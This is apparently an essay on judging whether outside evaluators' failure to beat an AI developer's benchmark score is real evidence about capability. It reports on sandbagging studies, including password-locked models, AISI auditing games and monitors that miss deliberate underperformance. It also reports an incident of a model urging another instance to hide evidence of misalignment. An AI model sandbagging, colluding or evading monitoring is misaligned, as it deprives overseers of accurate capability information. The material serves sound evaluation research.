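Independent evaluators can often reproduce a developer's score. Epoch AI compared its own scores for eight models on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, with the developers' published scores and found no statistically significant differences. GPT-5, for example, scored 85.7% in OpenAI's test and 84.5% in Epoch's. But for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024, Epoch got an average of 55% over 16 runs, against a claimed 65%. Epoch suspected that the settings differed, but couldn't identify the cause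 because developers often publish scores without the prompt or the temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's answers are).

A developer may change the score that challengers are trying to beat. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that a draft of OpenAI's launch post put Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score at 98.6%, and the published post put it at 99.99%. ARC Prize got 98.6% at maximum reasoning effort and 99.9% at the high setting, so a change of setting may explain most of the revision. A challenger therefore needs the exact settings as well as the score. If the developer won't share them, the challenger should say that it couldn't attempt a reproduction, and the developer shouldn't present the challenger's failure to beat the score as confirmation of it.

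If the challenger did reproduce the score, or came close, a reader should ask four more things:

- Did the attempt to beat the score use the same version of the model, the same tasks and the same scoring rule? If not, the result may answer a different question, as Epoch's did for o3.
- How different was the challenger's route? An attempt that kept most of the developer's scaffold was close to a rerun.
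- Which tasks did each team solve? With only the totals, nobody can tell whether the two methods together would have beaten the reported score.
- How hard did the challenger look for its own mistakes? A team that has read its failed runs, corrected the scoring and tried a larger budget has a much better claim to have tested the model and not just its own software.

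## Skill, budget, access and incentives

A challenger can check its own work carefully and still have little chance of beating a score. Its staff may not know the right techniques, or may run out of time. The developer may not have given them the kind of access a better method needs. They may also have reasons to stop early or to keep a success quiet. Any of these could explain why the outsiders in the invented hacking case got only 28%, so a reader needs to know about all of them to estimate the outsiders' power.

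### Skill in two hacking contests

In March 2025, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, invited teams to enter AI agents in two hacking competitions. Entrants had to break into deliberately vulnerable programs and find hidden strings of text called flags. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports how many challenges each agent solved.

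| Agent | AI vs. Humans (20 challenges) | Cyber Apocalypse (62 challenges) |
|---|---|---|
| CAI | 19 | 20 |
| Palisade, using Claude Code | 19 | 5 |
| FCT | 19 | did not enter |
| Imperturbable | 19 | did not enter |
| Cyagent | 18 | did not enter |
| Project S1ngularity | 14 | did not enter |
| Palisade, using React&Plan | 14 | 2 |
| Palisade, using Aider | did not enter | 3 |

For AI vs. Humans, Palisade chose challenges that it expected its own React&Plan agent to solve about half the time. The agent solved 14 out of 20, more than expected, but four of the other six agents solved 19. If Palisade had tested only React&Plan, it would have reported 70% on challenges where other agents reached 95%.

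CAI's developers had spent about 500 hours on their scaffold, and Imperturbable's developer had spent 17. Both solved 19 challenges. Only one challenge was left, so the extra hours may have made CAI better in ways the contest couldn't show. Imperturbable's developer started from Claude Code and an existing hacking scaffold called EnIGMA, so the 17 hours built on a lot of work by other people. Most of the prompt changes were simple, such as telling the model not to guess flags and to inspect the task before choosing a strategy. Hours of work are therefore a poor measure of a challenger's skill, since someone who knows which tools to start from can sometimes catch up with a much larger effort in about two working days.

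Palisade's Claude Code agent tied with CAI in AI vs. Humans, but in Cyber Apocalypse, which began five days after that contest ended, it solved 5 challenges to CAI's 20. About two thirds of the challenges required interacting with an external machine, which Palisade hadn't designed its scaffold to do. If all 5 solutions came from the remaining third, roughly 21 challenges, the agent's success rate there was about 24%, compared with 8% overall. The missing feature may explain much of the shortfall, but the totals don't show how many of CAI's 20 solutions came from the same third.

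If a developer had reported 20 out of 62 and Palisade had tried to beat that score, all three of Palisade's agents would have failed badly. A reader who had judged Palisade by its results from the week before would have greatly overestimated its ability to beat the score. A challenger's record is a good guide to its ability only if the earlier tasks made similar demands on its software.

The contests also don't measure skill alone, because teams chose their own models and Petrov and Volkov don't list which model each agent used. React&Plan may have solved fewer challenges than Claude Code because it used an older model, not because its design was worse. A study of skill would have to give every team the same model.

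### The wrong scaffold for the model

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), Starace, an independent researcher, held the model constant and varied the scaffold. GAIA questions are written for general-purpose assistants and require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Starace ran five models with three scaffolds on 139 of these questions, with three attempts at each. One scaffold was ReAct, a simple loop of actions and results. Another divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater that reviewed progress. The third made the model write a full plan before acting.

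Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy on the harder questions ranged from 56% with ReAct to 84% with the planner, actor and rater. The scaffold's structure probably does not explain all of this 28-point difference, because ReAct also had a web browser instead of a search tool and lacked a text editor. The figures also exclude runs that crashed because of a fault in how Anthropic's service and the test software exchanged data. When Starace counted those runs as failures, the difference shrank to 14 points.

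The other two scaffolds had identical tools, so comparing them is fairer. With the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, the plan-first scaffold scored 23% on the easier questions, well below both alternatives. With Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the same scaffold scored 86% on the harder questions, the best result of any combination. A challenger who has done well with one model can therefore fail with the next by reusing the same scaffold.

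Starace predicted that the choice of scaffold would matter less for more capable models. On the easier questions, excluding crashed runs, the gap between the best and worst scaffold shrank as predicted, from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for the mid-sized Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. METR, by contrast, found that Claude Code and Codex did about as well as its own scaffolds. The results may differ because METR compared well-developed scaffolds on software tasks, whereas Starace switched off all the models' built-in reasoning, which may have made a scaffold that plans for the model more valuable.

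### Dated methods

Challengers can also use outdated models. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited academic papers that evaluate language models in medicine, law, coding, education and science. They compared the model in each paper with the best one publicly available when the researchers ran their tests, using Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number. In the median paper, the model was 10.45 points behind, more than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The lag was growing by about 4 points a year.

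Gringras and Salahshoor estimated most of the test dates because just 18.4% of the papers whose full text they examined stated them. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a model on the index, the median lag was only 3.52 points. The estimates may account for some of the larger figure, but researchers who record their dates may also be more careful to choose a current model.

This lag concerns which models researchers test, not how well they use them, so it is only indirect evidence about challengers, who have to use the developer's model. A group still testing last year's model is probably also using last year's methods, but the audit doesn't establish that. Its findings about missing details are more directly relevant. Among papers on reasoning models, only 21.2% of the full texts disclosed whether the researchers had switched reasoning on. Without that information, a reader can't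 tell whether a low score came from a serious attempt.

Small weaknesses in a set-up also multiply. Gringras and Salahshoor calculate that a set-up which keeps 95% of a model's performance on each of nine aspects, such as tools and prompts, keeps only 63% overall, and one that keeps 90% on each keeps 39%. They treat the aspects as independent for simplicity and acknowledge that strength in one can make up for weakness in another. If the ceiling in the invented case were 45%, a team at 95% on all nine would score about 28%, so the outsiders could have got their result without making any serious mistake.

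### Five weeks on InterCode-CTF and six days with o1-preview

Skilled people still need time to raise a model's score. Petrov and Volkov say Palisade took five weeks to raise GPT-4o's score on InterCode-CTF, a set of high-school-level hacking tasks, from a reported 40% to 92%. According to *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, however, the 40% came from the older GPT-4, which solved 40 of the 100 original tasks in 2023.

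Palisade dropped 15 tasks that its agents couldn't fairly attempt, mostly because the tasks needed unavailable internet resources. On the other 85, with a set-up like the original one, GPT-4o solved 26 tasks in one try (30%) and 43 in ten tries (50%). With Palisade's improved set-up, it solved 79 within five tries (92%). The fairest comparison is therefore between 50% and 92%. The improved set-up allowed up to 30 steps per try instead of 10, but a closely related version limited to 10 steps solved 77 tasks.

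With the original set-up, GPT-4o had also done worse than GPT-4, which solved 40 of the same 85 tasks in one try. Someone who trusted those scores would have concluded that OpenAI's newer model was worse at hacking.

The improvements were ordinary. Palisade let the model see its full history of commands instead of the last five, installed tools that it kept trying to use, and had it reason before each action. Palisade's best version, which used o1-preview for planning and GPT-4o for everything else, solved 81 tasks. The researchers then changed one feature at a time. The agent solved 73 tasks without the fixed output format, for example, and 78 without the extra software packages. A challenger could have missed any one of these improvements and still scored far above the earlier results. The gap was large and there were many ways to close most of it, so even an imperfect team had a high chance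 of detecting it.

The models may have seen some of the tasks in training. When Palisade told an agent to submit flags without solving the tasks, it got nine right, seven of them within two turns. Without those nine, GPT-4o's improved score is still at least 70 out of 76, which is also 92%. The training data could have included other tasks, but memorised answers alone don't explain why the same model improved so much with a better scaffold.

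METR had far less time with o1-preview in 2024. OpenAI (2024) reports in its o1 system card that METR received an early version on 26 August and o1-preview on 3 September, and finished testing on 9 September. METR's agents did no better with the new models than with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model on METR's tasks. METR said that it couldn't confidently put an upper bound on the models' capabilities, though a developer could have presented the result as reassuring.

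In METR's evaluation, o1-preview did worse than existing public models with a simple scaffold, but small changes, such as choosing among several possible actions at each step, brought it level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Many of the remaining failures looked fixable, and only a small proportion seemed to reflect fundamental limits. METR also thought that more computing power or a little fine-tuning would raise the results. In its preliminary evaluation of GPT-4o earlier that year, METR had found that four of ten failed runs succeeded after it patched them.

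Palisade and METR worked with different models and tasks, so nobody can calculate from these cases how much an extra month of work would help. But METR's experience suggests that an attempt ended too soon if the last few days of work produced a large improvement and most of the remaining failures still look fixable, because a few more days would probably help again. Failing to beat the developer's score at that point is weak evidence, though it would be stronger if the team's last five ideas had made no difference.

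A challenger's working time can also be much shorter than its official period of access. METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max over two weeks in November 2025. It received an early version on 4 November and what became the final version on 7 November. On 12 November, it learned that a bug might have affected the results and that it should ideally rerun the tests. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later. METR allowed 32 million tokens per attempt and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million, so staff time was probably a more serious limit than the token budget.

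Even an experienced evaluator can't give every model the same attention. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models in its original time-horizon paper and did lighter work on the rest. A reader should therefore ask how much time the team spent on the model in question, not how much it usually spends.

### What each kind of access can rule out

A challenger with ordinary access through an API (an interface for sending requests to a model on the developer's servers) can change the prompts, the tools, the scaffold and the number of tries. If it fails to beat the developer's score, that is some evidence that such changes would not have raised the score. But the API may restrict these changes too. The API METR used for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had no setting for requesting several candidate answers at once, so METR's scaffold needed more tokens for each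 action.

Outsiders using an API usually can't tell what a model would have done without its safety training. Suppose the model in the invented case refused 8 of the 36 tasks that the outsiders failed. If it could have solved all eight, their score would have been 44%. The outsiders could find out by testing a version that doesn't refuse. If that version also scored 28%, they could rule out refusals as the reason for the low result.

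A special version of a model can remove one cause of low scores but introduce another. Before o1's release, US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the American and British government institutes for AI testing, evaluated a version without its full safety measures. That version had faults in how it called tools and formatted its answers, and the institutes had to work around them.

A challenger also needs the right version of the model, because capability can differ greatly between versions. In OpenAI's own tests of o1-preview, with 12 tries per task, a near-final version solved 26.7% of high-school-level hacking tasks and the final version solved 43.0%. On professional-level tasks, the score rose from 2.5% to 7.3%. A challenger who failed with the near-final version would have been using a much weaker model than the one OpenAI released.

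Many developers hide most of the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. A challenger who can read this reasoning has a better chance of telling whether the model misunderstood a task, made a mistake or underperformed on purpose (sandbagging). METR had this access for part of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and checked 81 transcripts for signs of sandbagging and other concerning reasoning. It read 30 by hand and used an automatic monitor on the other 51. The monitor flagged seven, and METR judged all seven false alarms.

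METR had previously found that the monitor caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging. If it is equally good at catching real ones, and the model had openly reasoned about sandbagging in 5% of its runs, the monitor would have had about an 87% chance of catching at least one case among the 51 runs. At a rate of 1%, the chance would have been only about 33%. The check was therefore fairly likely to catch frequent, open sandbagging but much less likely to catch the occasional kind. It could not catch a model that kept its intentions out of its written reasoning. METR acknowledged that its evidence was weak and that it might not find direct evidence even if the model was sandbagging.

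Fine-tuning access lets a challenger test whether a modest amount of extra training would raise the score. The training may also bring out a capability that the model is hiding.

Outside evaluators can't answer some questions even with more access to the model. OpenAI had reported incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR thought that further training might make such models better at evading the company's monitoring rather than less likely to try. It wrote that a traditional pre-release evaluation can't determine which has happened, because outsiders would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

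### Assurances instead of access

METR asked OpenAI about things it couldn't check for itself regarding GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI said that it had shared its best elicitation techniques, hadn't artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities, had put no direct pressure on the model during training to hide misaligned reasoning, and knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's main results. METR published a summary of these assurances but hadn't verified them.

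This was a sensible way to use two weeks, and publishing the list lets readers see which parts of the conclusion depend on OpenAI's assurances. But those assurances cover only what OpenAI knows, and it may have overlooked a powerful technique.

Suppose a developer says it has shared its best methods with a challenger, whose power is 0.8 if that is true and 0.3 if it isn't. Suppose also that a reader thinks this assurance has an 80% chance of being correct if there is a gap. The average power is then 0.7, and a failure lowers the probability of a gap from 50% to about 23%, instead of the 17% that a power of 0.8 would give. The reader should judge the assurance by assuming there is a gap, because that is when the developer is most likely to have missed or withheld something. The developer's good record in cases where there was nothing to find is less relevant.

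### When the client chooses the auditor

A developer that hires outsiders to test its score usually hopes they will fail to beat it. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment on what happens when companies choose and pay their own auditors. The researchers worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India, where heavily polluting plants had to hire an outside firm each year to measure their emissions.

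The researchers randomly moved about half of 473 plants to a new system. Each of these plants had to use a randomly assigned auditor, paid a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technical staff made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how accurate their readings were.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to make such a false report, and the plants responded by polluting less. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives and oversight, not from better-qualified auditors.

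In a summary of the experiment, Duflo and colleagues report that auditors under the old system found 7% of plants over the limit for particulate pollution, when 59% really were. Even if every reported violation was genuine, the auditors caught only 7 of every 59 violators, a power of about 12%. Of every 93 plants with a clean report, 52 were violators. A clean report therefore lowered the probability of a violation from 59% to 56% at best, so it was almost no evidence that a plant complied.

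Plants under the old system paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that cost about 40,000 to do properly, so many auditors probably skipped some of the measurements. AI developers could get a similar result without anyone falsifying anything, by paying a challenger for three days of work on a problem that needs a month. The challenger could then honestly report that it failed to beat the score.

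The experiment can't show how large the effect would be for AI. Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply in other sectors, and because they introduced all the changes together, they can't isolate the effect of paying auditors from a central pool. AI evaluators may also care more about their public reputation than small audit firms in Gujarat did. But a weak AI evaluation is harder to detect. The researchers in Gujarat could send someone else to measure the same chimney, but no instrument measures a model's capability ceiling. Even if the outsiders in the invented case made only a half-hearted attempt, their 28% would still accurately record what they achieved.

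A challenger may stop early even if nobody pressures it to. Beating the developer's score creates extra work, since the team has to rule out luck, cheating and faulty tasks, and the developer may dispute the result. A failure that roughly matches the developer's score is much less likely to attract questions. A team that wants early access to the next model also has a reason not to embarrass the company that grants it.

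### Paying for success

A prize gives challengers the opposite incentive by paying them for raising the score. Palisade offered $7,500 for AI vs. Humans, and Petrov and Volkov recommend such bounties as a cheap way for developers to find capabilities they have overlooked.

Palisade invited nine start-ups that specialise in AI hacking, expecting them to welcome the publicity, but none accepted and most didn't reply. One other start-up, the team behind CAI, contacted Palisade uninvited. Petrov and Volkov suggest that the nine may not have needed to prove their abilities publicly, because they serve specific customers or have made their name in other ways. The prize money was also modest. Winning all of it would have earned CAI's team $15 for each of its 500 hours of development.

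If every entrant had done badly, Palisade would have learned very little about what the nine start-ups could have achieved. A developer that offers a bounty and receives no winning entry should therefore report who took part and how much work they did. Otherwise, readers can't rule out that the people most likely to succeed didn't take part because they had better-paid work.

### Successes that nobody hears about

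A challenger who succeeds may not be free to publish. For the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation, METR had signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's report. METR understood informally that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and said it had changed none of its conclusions because of the review. But it also said OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

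METR's account is good evidence that OpenAI didn't distort this report. It can't show how often such agreements block reports entirely, because readers never see those reports. Once a model is public, METR can freely publish results that required only public access, so the veto matters most for unreleased models and special access.

Challengers who find a better method may also keep it secret. A prompt that makes a model much better at hacking could help criminals if it became public. A company that sells security testing might prefer to keep the method for its own product. A criminal group would have even less reason to announce it.

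Developers therefore can't treat silence as if it were a failed attempt. Suppose one capable team has tried to beat a score, and readers would hear about it only if the team succeeded and published. Let r be the probability that a success becomes public. If there is a gap and the team has power p, the probability of a published success is pr, so the probability of silence is 1 − pr. If there is no gap, silence is certain. With a prior probability g, the probability of a gap after silence is

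P(gap, given silence) = g(1 − pr) / (g(1 − pr) + 1 − g).

If g is 0.5, p is 0.8 and r is 0.5, this comes to 0.3 / 0.8, or 0.375. An honestly reported failure by the same team would have lowered the probability to about 0.17. If only half of all successes become public, silence from a team with a power of 0.8 provides the same evidence as a reported failure from a team with a power of 0.4.

A common reassurance is that a model has been available for months and nobody has shown it can do better than the developer's score. This argument has some force if many capable people have tried and would have published a success. If nobody has tried, there was no chance of a better result, so its absence is not evidence about what the model can do.

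Silence can even be evidence for a gap if readers know that a team made an attempt and that teams normally publish their failures. Suppose the same team would publish a failure 90% of the time but a success only 50% of the time. If there is no gap, it stays silent 10% of the time. If there is one, it stays silent 42% of the time, mostly because it has succeeded and can't or won't say so. A reader who thought a gap was 50% likely should raise that to about 81% after hearing nothing from this team. If a developer invites five teams and publishes the results of three, readers have reason to ask what happened to the other two.

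## Testing challengers on capabilities known to be present

Skill, time and access all affect a challenger's chance of beating a score, but nobody can calculate the challenger's power from them. A more direct approach is to give the challenger models with a deliberately hidden capability and count how often the challenger finds it. Mayo checked her scales the same way, by weighing books of known weight.

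Drug researchers face a similar problem. If a new antidepressant does no better than a placebo, the drug may not work, or the trial may have been unable to detect its effect. The second explanation is a real possibility because established antidepressants often fail to beat a placebo too. ICH E10, an international guideline on control groups in drug trials, calls a trial's ability to tell an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one "assay sensitivity". Researchers can check it by giving a third group of patients an established drug. If that drug beats the placebo, the new drug's failure is evidence against it. If the established drug also fails, the trial provides almost no evidence about the new one.

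The equivalent in software testing is error seeding. A manager secretly adds 20 bugs to a program, and the testers find 18 of them, or 90%. If they have also found 45 genuine bugs, the manager can estimate that the program had about 50 and that five remain. This works only if the seeded bugs are about as hard to find as the genuine ones. Most of the problems with planted capabilities come from the same assumption.

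### Password-locked models

To plant a capability, the organisers need a model that can do a task but normally doesn't. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) describes models trained to answer well when the prompt contains a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it doesn't. The organisers can use the password to confirm that the capability is there and to estimate the score a full recovery would reach. They then try to recover the capability without the password.

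On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single good answer often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because each example contains less information and is easier to memorise. The quality of the examples mattered more than the number. When the researchers used answers from a weaker model, the locked models often stayed well below their password scores no matter how many answers they were trained on. Greenblatt and colleagues noted that this weakened the conclusions of Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, in which the company had fine-tuned the model on answers from an earlier Claude.

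A challenger may have no good answers to train on, especially if the model is better than any available expert. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore also tried reinforcement learning, which needs only a way of marking the model's own attempts. It recovered most of the hidden performance in coding and in explaining mistakes in code. It did worse in maths, where the locked model began by imitating a model so weak that it produced few correct answers to reward. The same team could therefore have high power on one task and low power on another.

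The 2024 locks weren't built to resist clever prompts, so they were a poor test of prompting. A follow-up, *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025), added a tougher kind of locked model, made by circuit-breaking. According to Mahran's summary in *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), prompting recovered the capability from both the password-locked and the circuit-broken models on multiple-choice questions. On a code-writing task, only fine-tuning recovered it from the circuit-broken model. Hofstätter and colleagues also tried steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity while it runs, but it failed even on the multiple-choice questions.

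A team that can only write prompts might therefore do very well in a multiple-choice trial but have almost no chance on code. In the hypothetical hacking case, the organisers would need to plant hacking capabilities and give the outsiders the same access as in the real attempt.

### Eighteen out of twenty

Suppose the outsiders receive 20 models, each with a hidden hacking capability, and recover the capability in 18. The best estimate of their power is 0.90, but they may have been lucky. A team with a power of about 0.72 would succeed on 18 or more models about 5% of the time, so 0.72 is the one-sided 95% lower bound.

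The same outsiders then fail to beat the developer's 30%. If a reader initially put the probability of a gap at 0.5, the failure lowers it to 0.09 if the outsiders' power is 0.90, or to 0.22 if it is 0.72. A cautious reader should use 0.22. Even recovering 20 out of 20 would give a lower bound of only 0.86 on their power, which would leave a 0.12 probability of a gap. To establish a power of at least 0.95, the team would have to recover 59 out of 59, which would take more than two years at two weeks per model. The organisers could allow only two days per model, but they would then be measuring a more hurried attempt than the one they care about.

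The calculation also assumes 20 independent tests of the same kind, but 20 similar locks may amount to something closer to one test. Greenblatt and colleagues locked different subjects with different passwords and found that training on one subject often unlocked the others. One method might therefore unlock most of the 20 models. The total can also hide low power against a particular type of lock. If the outsiders recovered all 15 capabilities behind one type and three of the five behind another, their estimated power against the second type is 0.6, with a lower bound of 0.19.

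The organisers must also check that each planted capability is present. *AuditBench* (2026) provides models with hidden behaviours, not hidden capabilities, for comparing auditing tools. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of these models, and only seven passed. To pass, a model had to show the planted behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and much more often than an ordinary model did. If only 11 of the 20 planted capabilities were present and a team found nine, its power would be about 0.82, but an organiser who hadn't checked would report 0.45. Organisers can prevent this mistake by running each locked model with its password.

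### The AI Security Institute's auditing game

The UK's AISI has tried something close to this test with its own staff. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a contest between two teams of three or four people. One team prepared five models, and the other had to work out which of them were sandbagging and on which tests. Two models were sandbagging, Cedar on many kinds of test and Oak only on hacking challenges. Baobab, Maple and Yew did not sandbag, but the first team had given Baobab and Maple odd habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages, to make them look suspicious.

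In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours and couldn't train the models. They read transcripts, tried many different prompts and used probes, which look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. They classified only one of the five models correctly. They flagged all three honest models and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was not honest. The probes had found signs of deception in Cedar, but the auditors didn't trust them enough to act on the result.

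The auditors were right only about Oak, and partly for the wrong reason. They put a 75% probability on Oak sandbagging on the hacking challenges, where it was, and 92% on a reasoning test, where it wasn't. Taylor and colleagues think the auditors probably exaggerated their confidence, because winning required them to be at least 90% sure of each sandbagger.

In the second phase, the auditors had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models. They trained on a single correct answer from each test they tried. Cedar's scores rose sharply, and the auditors raised their probability that it was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. They also cleared Maple. But they changed their minds about Oak, which they now thought no more likely than not to be sandbagging, and finished with two correct verdicts out of five. They had the right method and the necessary access, but ran out of time before training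 any model on the hacking challenges. When the researchers did that after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 points, which they believe would have revealed the sandbagging.

By the end, the auditors had caught one of two sandbaggers. That result is nearly useless as an estimate of power, since one success in two is compatible with any power from about 1% to 99%. Taylor and colleagues say they can't give detection rates because they had too few models and only one auditing team. An earlier auditing game had more teams but only one model. *AuditBench* reports that three of the four teams found the model's hidden objective, which gives an estimated power of 75% and a lower bound of about 25%.

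The AISI auditors also had a harder job than a challenger because they had to distinguish sandbagging from other causes of a low score. Training on one example sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, by 10 points for Baobab on a set of science questions, which would be a false alarm for an auditor. A challenger who is allowed to fine-tune doesn't need to know why a score was too low, so a valid 10-point improvement on an honest model is a success.

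Some of the improvements weren't valid in this sense. One test was noughts and crosses against an opponent that always played the same way, so a model could win by copying the moves in its training example. Most of the models reached nearly 100%, but this doesn't show that they had a hidden skill at the game. Oak's 35-point rise is also doubtful, because its password raised its score by only 13 points. Most of the increase therefore came from something other than the planted capability. Organisers should compare a recovered score with the password score before they count it as a recovery.

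The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, a summary of the same work, concludes that methods relying only on a model's outputs were largely ineffective. The more promising methods needed more access than external evaluators often get. An outside team that recovers 18 of 20 capabilities by fine-tuning hasn't shown that it would have a power of 0.90 with the API-only access it may have afterwards.

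### From planted gaps to natural ones

Planted capabilities may be easier to recover than any a challenger would meet in practice. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their models to do the tasks well before hiding the skill, which may have made it easier to recover. In a toy experiment, they found that models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked by later fine-tuning. It is also difficult to hide a capability so that it stays hidden. *An Empirical Study of Methods for SFTing Opaque Reasoning* reports trouble training sandbagging models that could withstand even weak attempts to remove the behaviour.

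The planted problem is harder in other ways. AISI's first team tried to fool the auditors, whereas nobody is trying to hide a gap that exists because the developer's scaffold cuts off the instructions. In a practice round with simpler models, the auditors flagged none of the honest models and caught one of the two sandbaggers without any training. A team's measured power therefore depends partly on how the organisers hid the capability.

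Participants in such a trial also know that somebody has probably hidden a capability. Yew was a copy of a small public model, padded with extra layers that did nothing, and the auditors were still 95% sure it was sandbagging. They had expected it to be more capable than the small model they were using for comparison. In a real attempt, the outsiders don't know whether there is anything to find and may give up sooner. Including some models with no hidden capability, as AISI did, makes the test more realistic by giving the team a reason to doubt that there is anything to find.

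The bigger problem is that many natural gaps differ from the ones a password lock creates. The lock hides something the model would do if it received the right prompt. Greenblatt and colleagues say that recovering it may tell evaluators little about what a model could do with better tools or with training that teaches it new skills. Glazunov and Brand added a debugger in Naptime, and a team that is excellent at breaking locks might never think of doing that.

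Suppose half of the likely gaps in the hacking case resemble locked capabilities, and the other half come from missing tools or unfamiliar methods. If the outsiders have a power of 0.9 against the first half and 0.3 against the second, their overall power is 0.6. If they fail, the probability of a gap is then 0.29, compared with 0.09 if their power were 0.9 against every gap. The 0.3 is invented, because experiments with locked models can't measure it.

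Organisers could get closer to it by planting faults instead of capabilities. They would take a set-up that works well, spoil one part, such as a tool or the token limit, and report the lower score. The challengers would then try to beat that score with the same model. This is nearly the same as error seeding, and it tests whether a team notices the problems that METR calls spurious failures. Organisers could also reuse old cases. For example, a team could start from the original CyberSecEval prompt and try to match Naptime's results, though Glazunov and Brand's method is now public.

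Planted capabilities can't test whether a team can invent a new method, because organisers can plant only what they already understand. A bad result is therefore easier to interpret than a good one. A team that recovers only five of 20 fairly easy planted capabilities has little basis for claiming high power against natural gaps, while recovering 18 shows that a team is competent at one part of the job.

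### When the model underperforms on purpose

Natural gaps have various causes, and different teams may find different ones. But if a model is sandbagging, every challenger may see the same weak performance and reach the same wrong conclusion, and their agreement would then look like confirmation.

Mahran's preprint gives a theoretical reason to worry about this. A judge who reads only the final answers to maths problems can't distinguish a model that understands the reasoning from one that doesn't if both always give the same answers. More generally, Mahran argues that a model able to make every distinction a weaker model makes can, in principle, reply exactly as the weaker one would. The reverse is impossible, because a model that can't tell two questions apart must give both the same reply and will get one wrong if they need different answers.

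If a capable model imitates a weak one exactly, no behavioural test can tell them apart, however hard the questions are. Mahran therefore concludes that failure can't establish an upper limit unless evaluators assume the model is cooperating. A failed attempt is certain whether the model is weak or perfectly imitating a weak one, so Sober's likelihood ratio is 1 and the failure doesn't favour either explanation.

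The argument shows that exact imitation is possible, but not that any existing model will attempt it or could manage it. A model would have to know how the weaker model would answer and compute those answers without error. Mahran's mathematics also leaves out memory between questions and treats the ability to tell two inputs apart as all or nothing. Real imitations have been imperfect. When a prompt recovered a capability in *The Elicitation Game*, the locked model had stopped imitating the weak model for that prompt.

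*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about an actual safety case, in which Google DeepMind argued from evaluations that a model lacked the abilities it would need to scheme against its developers. The reviewers object that the tests observed behaviour on particular tasks, while the claim was that the model lacked internal capabilities. They add that, judging by other safety-critical industries, behavioural tests alone aren't enough to justify a high-stakes deployment of a system whose workings nobody can inspect.

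Mahran's result covers only tests that leave the model unchanged. Fine-tuning and adding random noise to the weights both change the model. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) found that ordinary models got worse as the researchers added noise, while sandbagging models often improved before getting worse. A challenger who can change the weights therefore has a way to make progress where prompting fails. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) even claims that, with access to the weights, ordinary fine-tuning is enough to bring out hidden capability.

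That may be too optimistic. A 2026 paper, *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, tested whether training still works when the supervising people or models are much weaker than the sandbagger. Fine-tuning on the supervisor's answers followed by reinforcement learning worked, but neither step was reliable alone. According to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally...*, the combination recovered 88% to 99% of the model's full performance.

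The researchers then let the model tell whether it was being trained or used. With the weakest supervisor, the share recovered fell from 88% to 36% in maths and from 99% to 60% in science, since such a model can perform well during training and resume sandbagging afterwards. The Decoder notes that the hidden behaviour came from narrow fine-tuning and that the tasks were short, so results could be quite different for a model that had learned by itself to sandbag.

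The more likely sandbagging is, the more this should worry a reader of the hacking result. In 2025, Taylor and colleagues thought that the models of the time probably couldn't sandbag without being caught by basic monitoring. Suppose a reader thinks that a gap, if there is one, has a 10% chance of coming from sandbagging that no prompt or scaffold would reveal. The outsiders have a power of 0.9 against every other cause, so their overall power is 0.81, and their failure leaves a gap probability of 0.16 instead of 0.09. More than half of that remaining probability comes from sandbagging. No matter how many other teams then failed using only prompts and scaffolds, this reader's probability of a gap could never fall below about 0.09. To lower it further, somebody would have to retrain the model or look inside it.

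## How many failures would be enough

If one failed attempt leaves too much doubt about the developer's 30%, the developer can invite more teams. The number it needs is easiest to work out when every team has the same power, p, and the attempts are independent, so that knowing one team missed a real gap is no guide to whether the next will find it. All n teams then miss a real gap with probability (1 − p)^n. If g is the prior probability of a gap,

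P(gap, given n failures) = g(1 − p)^n / (g(1 − p)^n + 1 − g).

The table shows how many failures it takes to bring the probability of a gap below 0.05.

| Power of each team | Prior of 0.2 | Prior of 0.5 | Prior of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
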